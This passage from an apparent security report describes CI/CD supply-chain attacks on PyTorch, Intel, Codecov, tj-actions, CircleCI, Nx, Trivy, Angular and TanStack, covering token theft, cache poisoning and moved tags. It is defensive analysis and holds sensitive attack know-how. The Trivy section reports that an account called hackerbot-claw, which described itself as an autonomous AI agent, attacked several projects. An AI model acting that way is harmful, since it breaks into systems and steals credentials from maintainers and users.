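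The maintainers who merged the typo fixes had no reason to think they were granting access to a machine. Khan stresses that GitHub's reviewers did nothing wrong. In *14th January 2024*, a commentary on the PyTorch attack, Willison (2024) suggests that GitHub should make it clearer when approving a pull request also lets the contributor run workflows in future. That would help, since a maintainer learns almost nothing from reviewing a spelling correction about whether to trust the contributor with a server.

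PyTorch had reasons to keep its machines running between jobs. Around the end of 2021, a change to its build system by Eli Uriegas, *Set linux gpu instances to be non-ephemeral*, made some GPU machines persistent because the project was running short of capacity. According to its description, this came "at the expense of 'unclean' nodes". A second change by Uriegas did the same for other Linux machines, partly because creating so many new ones was hitting AWS and GitHub limits. The compromised runners may not have been among these machines. GitHub's *Autoscaling with self hosted runners* recommends ephemeral runners for projects that add and remove machines automatically.

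### From one runner to a company

A runner's value to an attacker also depends on the network around it. In their slides, Khan and Stawinski describe an attack on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source library for training large AI models. They used a typo fix and a malicious pull request to get onto a runner connected to Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and computers on Microsoft's internal network. An attacker could have tried to move from that runner to other machines with a developer's privileges.

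Khan's most extensive access was at Intel in 2024 and did not require a typo fix. An Intel project used `pull_request_target` to test code from forks, so Khan could use a pull request to obtain an employee's classic personal access token. With it, Khan could approve workflows and get onto a persistent runner whose network address Intel trusted. Khan could then search Intel's private repositories for further weaknesses.

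Every employee could make changes to one of those repositories. Its rules protected most branches but not those whose names matched a certain pattern, so anyone with an employee's token could run a workflow there and take the repository's secrets. One secret was a token for an automated account with administrator rights over Intel's entire GitHub enterprise. With it, Khan controlled 16,321 repositories in one restricted organisation alone and could have deleted more than 120,000 across the company.

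Khan gained this much access in stages rather than from any single runner, because each machine or repository held a credential with more privileges than the last. In two Intel organisations, 79% of the active personal access tokens had no expiry date, and 32% had ten or more kinds of permission. Intel's audit log did not record Khan's checks of what a token could access.

In these cases, a stranger could reach powerful credentials at several well-resourced companies. We can't tell from them how common the weakness was, because the researchers picked targets that looked vulnerable and paid well, and did not publish a count of failed attempts. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise* reports that Khan and Stawinski identified thousands of other repositories prone to the attack. In their slides, they mention just over 20 reports to companies.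 A scan can find a self-hosted runner in a public log, but establishing that the runner leads to a useful credential takes much more work.

*GitHub Actions exploitation* (Vincent, 2024) describes similar problems, using the programming language Haskell and the blockchain project Scroll as examples of how outsiders could get into internal networks through self-hosted runners. Khan and Stawinski's results are therefore unlikely to have depended on some peculiarity of their targets, though these examples don't show how common such problems are.

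Evidence that criminals were doing the same thing as the authorised attackers has to come from actual intrusions. Pellitteri and Lo Prete (2026), in *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors*, describe Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that compromised developers' computers and then set up its own runners on them. Like Khan, the attackers used a runner to keep access, but they installed their own and did not get in through a project's existing one.

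### The dispute with Meta

Stawinski and Khan reported the PyTorch attack to Meta on August 9, 2023, and Meta passed the report to a product team the next day. The researchers asked for an update in September, but Meta had none. On October 16, Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated and asked them to say if they disagreed, which they did the same day.

The researchers asked again in November and sent a sharper message on December 7. Meta replied that it had fixed the problem and that the delay was with the payment. On December 15, it awarded them $5,000, plus 10% for paying late, and explained its fixes in more detail. It also offered a call, which they declined. Stawinski published an account of the attack on January 11, 2024, the date given in *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration* (2024), an entry in the security company Wiz's incident database.

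The payment was small for an attack that reached PyTorch's release storage. Earlier in 2023, another researcher, Marcus Young, had received $10,000 for running code on a single PyTorch runner, without stealing credentials. Perhaps Meta regarded Stawinski and Khan's report as partly a repeat of Young's. The size of a bounty is a poor measure of how far an attack got. Young's report had also given PyTorch a chance to lock down its runners before Stawinski and Khan attacked them.

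Stawinski and Khan disagreed with Meta about what counted as a fix. They thought PyTorch should require approval for workflows from all outside collaborators, including previous contributors, but PyTorch chose other controls. The researchers conceded that they had not studied those controls closely enough to judge them, and neither side published a new test, so it is unclear from the public record whether the weakness was gone by October 2023.

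### PyTorch's own account

Later, in mid-2024, PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy (#128316)* added a section on build security to the project's public policy. The section does not mention the attack, but it acknowledges that some runners are still persistent and that jobs from unrelated pull requests can run on the same machine one after another. An outsider could therefore leave behind a program that accepts remote commands. The policy gives this as the reason PyTorch does not rely on GitHub's repository secrets.

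Under the policy, PyTorch accepts that someone may take over a test runner and tries to keep little on it worth stealing. Release builds must run on ephemeral machines and may not reuse files from a shared cache. Jobs that upload releases run in environments restricted to protected branches, which would have blocked the method Stawinski and Khan used to obtain secrets from a hosted runner. PyTorch keeps the credentials for its main download channels out of GitHub, even though a person must then complete each release by hand. It also forbids publishing compiled programs on GitHub's release pages, where anyone with write access could replace them.

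By then, PyTorch also required approval for workflows from contributors who were not members of the project. The researchers had recommended something close to this, although PyTorch's stated reason in the policy is to prevent misuse of expensive graphics processors. To avoid approving too many runs, PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access. A typo fix alone is no longer supposed to be enough to skip approval, but a patient attacker could try to skip it by earning write access. PyTorch limits the damage by letting only administrators and an automated merge account change the main and release branches.

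These rules are sensible responses to the 2023 attack, provided that PyTorch follows them. Readers can't tell from the policy whether an old secret remains in a forgotten workflow. The policy also doesn't cover the `GITHUB_TOKEN` of a later job, which was the first credential the researchers took. PyTorch's *Security Policy* still contained the same rules when PyTorch released version 2.6.0.

PyTorch has since begun to change the machines themselves. *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC*, a guide for PyTorch's developers in use in 2026, explains how to move jobs that run directly on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud into containers managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers. The guide supports both setups, and PyTorch can move a workflow over gradually.

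Containers may isolate an outsider's code better, but they don't rule out this kind of attack. Khan reports refining techniques against ephemeral runners managed by Actions Runner Controller, which PyTorch is adopting. PyTorch is also spreading its jobs over more companies' hardware. The PyTorch Foundation lists Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the organisations that contribute equipment, engineering work or expertise to its build system. A contributor's pull request may soon run on hardware that PyTorch does not own, so the Foundation's *PyTorch Multi-Cloud CI Working Group*, which is designing a common system for these machines, has drafted guidelines for securing them.

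## What Codecov, CircleCI and users of tj-actions disclosed

In the attacks on GitHub and PyTorch, the researchers first had to get their own pull request onto a runner. An attacker can also take credentials without sending the victim any code. They can alter a tool that the victim's jobs already download and run, as happened to a Codecov script in 2021 and the GitHub action `tj-actions/changed-files` in 2025. They can also break into the CI/CD service and copy its store of customers' secrets, as happened to CircleCI in December 2022.

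Most of the public evidence about the Codecov and CircleCI breaches comes from the companies themselves. Their accounts of how the intruders got in are fairly reliable, because each company could see its own systems better than any outsider and had no reason to invent embarrassing details. They could see much less of what happened afterwards, because thieves use stolen credentials on other organizations' systems.

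### One line in Codecov's uploader

In 2021, many customers used the Bash Uploader to send Codecov their test-coverage reports. It was a shell script that a job downloaded from Codecov and ran immediately. Codecov's GitHub action and its add-ons for CircleCI and Bitrise, another CI/CD service, used the same script.

Codecov kept the script in Google Cloud Storage. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the attacker found a key to this storage in a Docker image, a package of files from which a computer can start a container. Docker builds an image in layers, each recording the changes made by one step. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, the key no longer appears in the finished container but remains in the earlier layer. Codecov had published the image for customers who ran its software on their own servers, so anyone could download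 it and look through the layers.

Starting January 31, the attacker used the key to alter the script. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 separate periods, up to April 1, in which customers could have downloaded the altered version. The attacker added one line that sent the job's environment variables and repository address to an outside server. The line set a half-second timeout and ignored errors, so a failed transfer would not break the build or noticeably slow it.

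Running each job in a clean virtual machine did not protect customers, because they had asked for the script to run there. What each customer lost depended on what it had put in that job's environment. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a widely used program for setting up cloud systems, had losses that included the private key it used to sign its releases.

HashiCorp used the key to sign lists of hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so users can compare hashes to check that a download is genuine. Someone with the signing key could make a false list look authentic, but they would still need a way to get the altered program to users. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports no evidence that anyone misused the key or modified the company's software. HashiCorp had compared its releases with copies known to be good.

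Another customer ran the same script but had no secrets to replace. CircleCI lets customers group secrets into "contexts", which a job receives only if its configuration names them. According to the customer's account in The Chief I/O's *Codecov bash uploader security issue*, the job that ran the uploader had no context attached, so the added line had no secret variables to send.

#### The customer who checked

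Codecov learned of the attack on the morning of April 1, when a customer computed the hash of the downloaded script and found that it didn't match the hash Codecov had published on GitHub. The comparison worked because the stolen key let the attacker change the script in Google's storage but not the hash on GitHub.

Nobody reported a mismatch for 60 days. Codecov admits that it had not properly documented the check, which probably explains some of the delay. The attacker also kept switching between the altered script and the original, so a customer who checked only once could easily have received a clean copy.

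Codecov emailed affected customers on April 15, two weeks after it learned of the breach. It says it waited because it needed to investigate thoroughly and coordinate with federal law enforcement. Both reasons are plausible, but the stolen credentials kept working during those two weeks unless their owners happened to replace them.

On April 29, Codecov began giving customers a list of their variables that it had evidence the attacker had taken, and warned that the list was incomplete. It also privately shared evidence with those customers of how the attacker may have used the variables. Its public notices don't give the number of customers who lost secrets. Codecov could not determine who was responsible. Wiz (2021) reports that the attacker is known to have taken data from several customers' systems, and links to statements by Twilio, monday.com, Mercari and Rapid7.

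### The tags that moved

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a pull request or commit has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025.

A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, such as `@v45`, which the action's maintainers can move from one commit to another. When a job starts, GitHub downloads whichever commit the tag points to. On March 14, 2025, at 16:57:45 UTC, an attacker pointed all 361 tags of the changed-files action to one malicious commit, according to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025). Projects that used the action were therefore exposed without any change to their workflow files, even if they had stayed on version 1.0.0 for years, unless they had pinned the action to the hash of a clean commit.

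*Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that, on a Linux runner, the altered action downloaded a program and ran it with administrator rights. The program read the runner application's memory, and the action picked out the values marked as secrets and printed them in the job's log. Codecov's attacker got only what was in the environment when the uploader ran, whereas this program could also reach secrets meant for other steps.

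Log redaction did not hide the secrets because the action had encoded them twice in Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Any signed-in user could copy the secrets from a public repository's logs and decode them. Sharma found no evidence that the action sent the secrets to a remote server, so the attacker would have had to collect them from the logs.

Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells a program that monitors the network connections a job makes. The program raised an alert because the action had contacted an unexpected address to download the malicious code. By 20:00 UTC, about three hours after the tags moved, StepSecurity had found public repositories with secrets in their logs. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 the next day, and workflows that depended on it failed until GitHub restored a clean version eight hours later.

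#### From SpotBugs to tj-actions

The attacker moved the tags with a personal access token belonging to an automated account that helped maintain the action. Sharma did not know how the attacker had obtained it. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the theft back through two other open-source projects over the following weeks.

On November 28, 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a program that looks for errors in Java code, added a personal access token while troubleshooting one of the project's workflows, which used `pull_request_target`. Eight days later, the attacker opened a pull request that changed a build script the workflow ran, and stole the token. This pwn request, like the ones described earlier, relied on a workflow running code from a malicious pull request. It started the chain of thefts that reached users of `tj-actions/changed-files`, who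 could lose their secrets without receiving a malicious pull request themselves.

After waiting three months, the attacker used the maintainer's token on March 11, 2025, to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch containing a new workflow and deleted the branch within a second, but the workflow still ran. It encrypted all the repository's secrets and saved them as an artifact for the attacker to download. One of these secrets was the personal access token of someone who also maintained reviewdog, a project that publishes actions for checking code.

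That evening, the attacker used the second token to point the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` to malicious code, and pointed it back after an hour and 49 minutes. In that time, the `tj-actions/changed-files` repository ran one of its own workflows, which called `reviewdog/action-setup@v1` through another action and leaked the automated account's token. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) notes that several other reviewdog actions called `action-setup@v1`, so users could be exposed whatever version of those actions they had chosen.

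The attacker's first known target after that was Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Coinbase had started using `tj-actions/changed-files` in its `agentkit` project only on March 7. On March 14, at 15:10 UTC, the project ran a version of the action that the attacker had written to target it, and leaked a token with write access to the repository. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37. Twenty minutes later, the attacker moved all the action's tags, which exposed its other users. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged the project or its other assets.

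The order of events in this reconstruction is well supported. The SpotBugs maintainer confirmed that the token stolen in December was later used to invite the throwaway account, and Gil and colleagues recovered commits that the attacker had tried to hide by making them in forks under accounts that later disappeared. Some evidence was missing because GitHub's audit log does not record tag changes for organisations on its free plan. Wiz at first suspected that the attacker had got into reviewdog through its automatic invitations to contributors, but withdrew the idea when reviewdog's owner found that someone had taken over an existing member's account.

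The attacker's reasons remain unclear. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have spent the three months waiting for a valuable target to adopt the action. They could not explain why someone so careful then printed the secrets of potentially thousands of projects in public logs, where the attack was bound to attract attention.

#### How many repositories leaked secrets

SC Media first reported that more than 23,000 repositories used the action. Its later article, *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*, cited a figure from the security company Endor Labs of 218 repositories that had leaked secrets, slightly under 1% of those using the action.

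Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that Endor Labs looked at 5,416 repositories that referred to the action and found that 614 had run it during the period in question. Some of the 614 had pinned it to a clean commit, and others had run it before the attacker moved the tags.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for exposed secrets, separately counted runs instead of repositories. It found 1,104 runs during the attack in about 14,000 repositories whose workflow files had mentioned the action in the previous six months. Of these runs, 276 showed signs of the malicious code, including 15 that had no secrets to leak. Owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the true number could be higher. Both companies' figures cover public repositories. A private repository could leak secrets in the same way, but only to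 people who could already read its logs.

GitGuardian found 603 exposed secrets. Of these, 466 were the short-lived tokens that GitHub issues to each job. The rest included keys for Amazon's cloud, passwords for the image registry Docker Hub and personal access tokens. GitGuardian could confirm that only 1% of all the secrets still worked, and credits owners with acting promptly. But the job tokens, 77% of the total, would have expired anyway. Among the 137 longer-lived secrets, about six still worked, or roughly 4%, which is still low.

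Larger numbers are still cited. Gil and colleagues counted almost 160,000 repositories at the third level of dependence on `reviewdog/action-setup`, meaning that they used it through a chain of other actions. SecurityWeek set this figure beside Endor Labs' count because it measures how far an attack could have spread. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) says that the attack compromised tens of thousands of workflows, but neither count of actual runs supports this. It also reports that in March 2026 an attacker moved a tag of another action, `xygeni-action`, to code that gave remote control of the runner. Such control could do much more harm per victim than printing secrets to a log.

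It is harder to establish what anyone did with the leaked secrets. In *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack*, Stiliadis (2025) reported no evidence that the attack had affected packages or containers built by the exposed projects, but first published that assessment only a day after the attacker moved the tags.

#### Checking the right hours

In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told users to examine runs of `tj-actions/changed-files` from the start of March 12 to noon UTC on March 15. The early start makes sense given the attempt on Coinbase. By Sharma's timeline, GitHub removed the action two hours after that period ended, so a project that examined only runs from that period could have missed a leak.

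In Eclipse iceoryx's *Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation's security team reports no leaks in the 16 runs it examined for a project using the action's `v45` tag. All 16 took place between March 10 and the early morning of March 13, before the attacker moved that tag, so a clean result was expected and doesn't show whether any run on March 14 leaked credentials. The team warned the project's developers that it might have missed something and asked them to look through the logs themselves.

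### CircleCI's central store

The attacker at Codecov had to wait for customers to run the altered script, while the intruder at CircleCI could take secrets even from customers who had not run a job recently.

In its incident report, CircleCI (2023) dates the start of the breach to December 16, 2022, when malware infected an engineer's laptop. The company's antivirus software did not detect it. The engineer logged in to CircleCI's systems with a password and a second factor, and the malware stole the session cookie that the browser received afterwards. The systems treated anyone with that cookie as already logged in, so the intruder could act as the engineer from another computer without the second factor.

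The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems. The intruder used that privilege to explore the systems on December 19 and copy data from several databases on December 22. The data included customers' environment variables, tokens and keys for outside services.

CircleCI had encrypted the data at rest (on disk), which protects it if someone steals a disk or a backup without the key. But CircleCI has to give each job its secrets in a usable form, so a program on its servers must decrypt them, and it needs the encryption keys in memory while it runs. The intruder had enough access to take the keys from a running process. Encrypted storage had not helped in Travis CI's 2021 fault either.

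This theft did not involve any customer's build code. A customer could have used a fresh machine for every job, refused all pull requests from strangers and pinned every action, and still have lost any secret it had stored with CircleCI. Storing fewer long-lived secrets there would have helped, and CircleCI now recommends OIDC for that reason.

On December 29, a week after the theft, a customer told CircleCI about suspicious activity on GitHub. CircleCI confirmed the next day that someone had compromised that customer's GitHub token, and on December 31 it began replacing all customers' GitHub tokens, before it knew whether anyone else was affected. By January 4, it had worked out how the intruder got in and how much they had reached. That evening, California time, it told all customers to replace every secret they had stored.

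The stolen keys opened other companies' systems, which CircleCI could not see into, so it told customers, "there is no way for us to know if your secrets were used." Fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access by the time CircleCI published its report. That number is a minimum, since it excludes any customers who had not noticed an intrusion or had chosen not to report it. CircleCI did not disclose in the report how many customers' secrets the intruder copied. It named the malicious program on the laptop but did not explain how it got there.

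### The three incidents compared

| | Codecov | `tj-actions/changed-files` | CircleCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Storage key in a public Docker image | Access token stolen by way of SpotBugs and reviewdog | Malware on a laptop, then a stolen login session |
| What was exposed | Environment variables of jobs that ran the uploader | Secrets in the runner's memory, printed in logs | Secrets in the company's databases, whether or not a job ran |
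| When | 108 periods from January 31 to April 1, 2021 | About 21 hours from March 14, 2025, after an earlier attempt on Coinbase | Theft on December 22, 2022 |
| Detection | A customer's hash check on April 1 | StepSecurity's network monitoring on March 14 | A customer's report on December 29 |
| Public warning | April 15 | March 14 | January 4, 2023 |
| Recovery | Codecov revoked the storage key; customers replaced their credentials | GitHub restored a clean version; users deleted logs and replaced secrets | CircleCI revoked the tokens it could; customers replaced the rest |

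In each case, someone outside the breached organisation noticed first. Codecov and CircleCI had their own security monitoring, but the intruders used a valid storage key at Codecov and a valid login session at CircleCI, and such access is hard to tell apart from normal work until somebody has a reason to look. CircleCI later used its logs to date the intruder's movements almost to the day.

### The cost of replacing credentials

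Rotating a credential means creating a new one, replacing the old one everywhere it is used, and then revoking it. Revoking the old credential first is safer but breaks anything that still depends on it.

CircleCI could do some of this for its customers. It revoked the tokens that customers used to control CircleCI, and worked with the code-hosting services GitHub and Bitbucket to replace the tokens that gave it access to customers' code. Replacing the GitHub tokens took a week, even though GitHub let CircleCI send requests faster than usual. CircleCI could not replace customers' Amazon keys or database passwords, but it wrote a script to help customers list their stored secrets and added a date field to one of its APIs so that they could confirm that a new value had taken effect.

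The UK Ministry of Justice runs many of its applications on a shared system, the Cloud Platform, and its teams used CircleCI to install new versions. The ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* describes its response to CircleCI's warning. Each team had given CircleCI an account in its own area of the platform and chosen the account's permissions. Some accounts could read every secret in their area. The ministry then discovered that teams had also shared accounts between areas, so the exposure was wider than it had first thought. It couldn't determine exactly which secrets an intruder might have reached, and decided to replace all of them.

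The ministry began with the CircleCI accounts, then moved on to the platform's other accounts. Next it replaced Amazon keys in the areas that CircleCI could access, and then everywhere else. It wrote instructions for teams to replace their remaining secrets, and finally cleaned up keys that people had created by hand. The ministry recorded 673 hours and 34 minutes, or about four weeks, although the start and end times it logged are a day closer together. That figure is elapsed time, not hours worked, but some of the old secrets may have stayed valid for most of it. Afterwards, the ministry added a scanner, Trivy, which attackers later compromised, and planned to replace stored keys with temporary Amazon credentials.

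Small projects have the same difficulty. After the Codecov attack, a developer at openSUSE, which makes a version of Linux, found only two secrets to deal with, a username and a password. In the ticket *handle codecov Bash Uploader Security Update* (okurz, 2021), the developer was unsure whether anything still used them or whose account they belonged to, and planned to delete them and "see what happens". Codecov also found it very hard to establish when its own keys had been created, where they were in use and how to revoke them, and ended up building a tool to keep track of them.

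Leaked signing keys are worse, because people outside the organisation rely on them. HashiCorp had to replace a signing key twice. In 2021, it revoked the key exposed through Codecov within a week of hearing about the attack. It also had to release patches for five versions of Terraform, because the program automatically checks the signatures of add-ons it downloads and would otherwise have kept using the old key.

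HashiCorp was also a CircleCI customer. As a precaution after the CircleCI breach, it replaced the signing keys for its Linux packages and Apple programs on January 23, 2023, but did not revoke the old keys until April 24. The delay gave users three months to fetch the new keys and download software again, but if the intruder had the old keys, signatures made with them would have passed users' checks until the end of April.

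## Attacks that went from a pull request to published malware

Stawinski and Khan could have tampered with PyTorch's releases, but they stopped and wrote a report. Between August 2025 and May 2026, intruders at three other open-source projects, Nx, Trivy and TanStack, published malware under the project's own name. Each intrusion began with a stranger's pull request and a `pull_request_target` workflow. At Nx, the first job held a token that could write to the repository. At Trivy, it held a personal access token that worked in several repositories. At TanStack, the maintainers had tried to keep anything worth stealing out of the job.

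### Nx: a title that ran as a command

Nx is a JavaScript build tool with about six million installations a week. On August 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that checked pull request titles by pasting each one into a shell script, which allowed expression injection. According to the security company Socket, they then fixed the main branch but left the vulnerable workflow on outdated branches, where an outsider could still start it. In their advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* reproduces, the maintainers explain that they hadn't seen how the flaw could expose secrets, because the title check had none.

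The title check had a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access. GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but older repositories such as Nx's kept the previous setting. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity* that the attacker used the token to create a branch with an altered build script and then started the publishing workflow on that branch. The script sent the attacker the project's access token for npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Stawinski and Khan had taken PyTorch's secrets in much the same way two years earlier.

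On August 26, the attacker used the npm token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. The malware searched users' computers for credentials and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. The attacker had deleted branches and workflow runs, so the maintainers, with outside help, had to work backwards from the npm token to reconstruct the attack. But they knew almost at once that the packages had not come from their own release process, because they lacked provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built a package.

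Nx then replaced its stored npm tokens with npm's trusted publishing, in which a workflow identifies itself with an OIDC token. It now requires a person to approve each release with a second factor.

### Trivy: one token and two attacks

Aqua Security's Trivy scans software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of organisations run it in their build jobs. On February 28, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw opened pull request #10254 in Trivy's repository. The account described itself as an autonomous AI agent and was attacking several projects that week. A `pull_request_target` workflow in the repository fetched the fork's code and ran an action from it to install the programming language Go. The pull request had changed that action to run the attacker's commands.

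*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the attacker's download command appeared in the output of the resulting run at 03:28 UTC. At 03:47, someone used a stolen personal access token to push a commit directly to the repository. The commit defaced the project's README with a message claiming that the token had been too powerful and was now revoked.

The token probably leaked the day before the run that Sharma examined, although Sharma concludes that hackerbot-claw stole it through this pull request. Robert, a blogger, relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs. It shows that another pull request, #10252, opened and closed at 00:18 on February 27, and that someone was already using the stolen token at 12:01 that day, more than 15 hours before the run. BoostSecurity, in *MegaGame10418*, recovered the earlier pull request's commit, which involved the same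 Go installation action. If the token leaked that early, the 19 minutes are only the gap between the run Sharma examined and one conspicuous use of the token.

The maintainers believe the same attacker was likely behind both pull requests, because the country code, software identifier and token hash matched. That is reasonable but not conclusive. A matching hash means the token was the same, but two attackers could each have stolen it from the same workflow.

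According to the logs, a script began deleting Trivy's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 at 00:14 on March 1. Thirteen minutes later, the attacker renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. Sharma, citing Aqua's disclosure, writes that the attacker also used the token to publish a suspicious version of Trivy's code editor extension.

#### How Trivy's own release process built the malware

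Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced credentials. The larger attack came on March 19, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). At about 17:43 UTC, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner in a workflow, and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs it. The attacker also used aqua-bot, one of the project's automated accounts, to start the release process, which built and published a malicious Trivy 0.69.4.

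ramimac (2026), in *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise*, traces how malicious code got into that build. The tag for version 0.69.4 led to two imposter commits, one posing as a regular Trivy contributor's work and the other as part of `actions/checkout`. An imposter commit exists only in a fork, but GitHub makes it available under the original repository's name to anyone who asks for its hash. The false version of `actions/checkout` downloaded malicious source files and added them to the build. Pinning an action to a hash would not help here unless somebody had checked that the hash belonged to a genuine release.

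The attacker disguised the moved tags too, by copying the author, dates and message of each original commit. The forgeries were still detectable because they lacked GitHub's signature and some commits dated 2021 or 2022 had a parent commit dated March 2026. Workflows that used the tags appeared to run normally because the altered action stole credentials and then ran the real scan. On hosted runners, it read secrets from the runner application's memory, as the malware in `tj-actions/changed-files` had done a year earlier.

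Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC that evening. But on March 22 the attacker published images of two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who pulled the affected tags, including `latest`, between the evening of March 19 and the early hours of March 23. Aqua reports no sign that the attack reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems.

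#### Did incomplete rotation link the attacks?

Aqua says its credential rotation in early March "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. Robert reports a finding from BoostSecurity that is consistent with this account. The token stolen in February belonged to aqua-bot, the account that started the malicious release in March.

How the attacker kept access is less certain. BoostSecurity thinks that Aqua probably never revoked the February token. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua rotated its credentials over a few days instead of revoking all the old ones at once, so the attacker "could have" used an old token to steal the new secrets. If BoostSecurity is right, Aqua needed a better inventory of its credentials. Even a complete inventory would not have been enough if the attacker stole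 the new secrets during the rotation, because Aqua also had to cut off the attacker before issuing them.

The identity of the March attacker is also uncertain. The malware contained the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua considers that attribution plausible but says the name could be a false flag. The surviving access links the March attack to the February theft, but it doesn't prove that the hackerbot-claw account belonged to TeamPCP.

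### How a job without secrets can endanger one that has them

After cases like these, a maintainer might keep testing outsiders' code under `pull_request_target` but give the job a read-only token and no secrets. Khan considered such workflows safe, and they kept appearing as false positives in searches for vulnerable projects, until Khan found that they could poison the build cache. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) explains how.

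A job packs its downloaded libraries into an archive and saves the archive in the repository's cache under a name, called a key. The key often combines the operating system's name with a hash of the lockfile, which lists the exact version of each library. A later job with the same lockfile computes the same key, downloads the archive and unpacks it.

The hash in the cache key is computed from the lockfile, so it doesn't verify the contents of the archive. Khan found that GitHub's server accepted whatever key and archive a job sent. An open-source project's lockfile is public, so an attacker can compute the key that a release job will look for and save malicious files under it. When the release job unpacks the archive, it doesn't check for files outside the expected folder, so the archive can overwrite the project's build scripts or the files of an action that the job is about to run.

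#### Why a read-only token does not stop the write

A workflow's `permissions` setting controls the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The cache uses a separate credential, the runtime token, which GitHub gives to every job so that the runner can store caches and artifacts. So a job limited to `contents: read` can't change the repository's code, but it can still save files to the cache.

Malicious code can exploit this by taking the runtime token from the runner's memory and contacting the cache service itself. It can also alter the library folder and wait for the workflow's own caching step to save the folder when the job ends.

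GitHub separated caches by branch, and a job could restore entries from its own branch or the default branch. A `pull_request_target` run counted as a run on the default branch, so until June 2026 it wrote to the same cache that release jobs used. Running the release job on a fresh virtual machine gave no protection, because the job downloaded the malicious files from the cache.

An attacker still couldn't overwrite a saved cache entry, but could wait for the project to update its libraries, which changes the key, or force old entries out by filling the cache with junk. GitHub's usual limit is 10 gigabytes per repository. In 2024, GitHub removed the excess only about once a day, but a stolen runtime token kept working for six hours, even after the job had ended. Khan reported the long-lived token to GitHub, which replied that it did not present a significant security risk.

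Around the end of 2024, GitHub stopped accepting cache writes from jobs that had finished, which made attacks harder. In November 2025, it began removing excess entries immediately, which made attacks easier because an attacker could fill the cache, push out the real entries and replace them within a single run.

#### Two tests on Angular

Khan first tried cache poisoning on a prominent project in March 2024. Angular, Google's framework for building web applications, ran tests on outsiders' pull requests in a `pull_request_target` job with a read-only token. Google could not reproduce the problem in a copy of the repository and allowed Khan to test the real one. A scheduled workflow ran Khan's command, but the poisoned entry also replaced a project file with an out-of-date version, which broke Angular's builds. Google set its payment at $1,000 because only the documentation websites were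 at risk.

The second test went much further. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a workflow that Angular's developers added to a supporting repository in December 2025. The workflow only printed details of each pull request, including the branch name, but this left it open to expression injection. It had a read-only token and no secrets.

Khan used the injection to poison the repository's cache. The next day, a scheduled workflow that updates Angular's libraries restored the poisoned files, which sent Khan the personal access token of `angular-robot`, an automated account. The job with the injection had no access to that token, but it had put code in the cache that the scheduled job later ran.

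Khan stole the automated account's token but did not carry out the rest of the attack, a plausible plan to take over Angular. The token could not change code in the main Angular repository, but it could alter the account's own pull requests, and those changes did not cancel existing approvals. Khan argued that an attacker could wait for maintainers to approve an update to an action and then swap in an imposter commit. If a maintainer merged the altered update, the next workflow to use the action would leak a private key with administrator rights over the main repository. Google accepted this reasoning and paid $31,337.

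### TanStack: the worked example

Khan published the second Angular attack in March 2026. Two months later, an attacker used the same technique on TanStack, which makes libraries for web applications.

A `pull_request_target` workflow at TanStack measured how each pull request affected the size of the project's packages. The maintainers knew this was risky, so they split the work into two jobs. One built the pull request's code with a read-only token, and the other posted the result as a comment. They also configured `actions/checkout` not to leave its token on disk. But the build job used a setup action that included a caching step, and the release workflow used the same action.

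The times below come mostly from TanStack's *Postmortem*, which its founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote on the day of the attack.

| Time on May 11, 2026 (UTC) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10:49 | The attacker opens pull request #7378 from a fork created the previous day. The `pull_request_target` workflows start without approval, while the ordinary `pull_request` workflow waits for it | GitHub's records |
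| 11:11 | The attacker pushes a commit containing a script of about 30,000 lines, and the size-measuring job builds it | GitHub's records of the push and the run |
| 11:29 | A 1.1-gigabyte entry appears in the main branch's cache, under the key that the release workflow will request | Cache record; investigators infer who wrote it |
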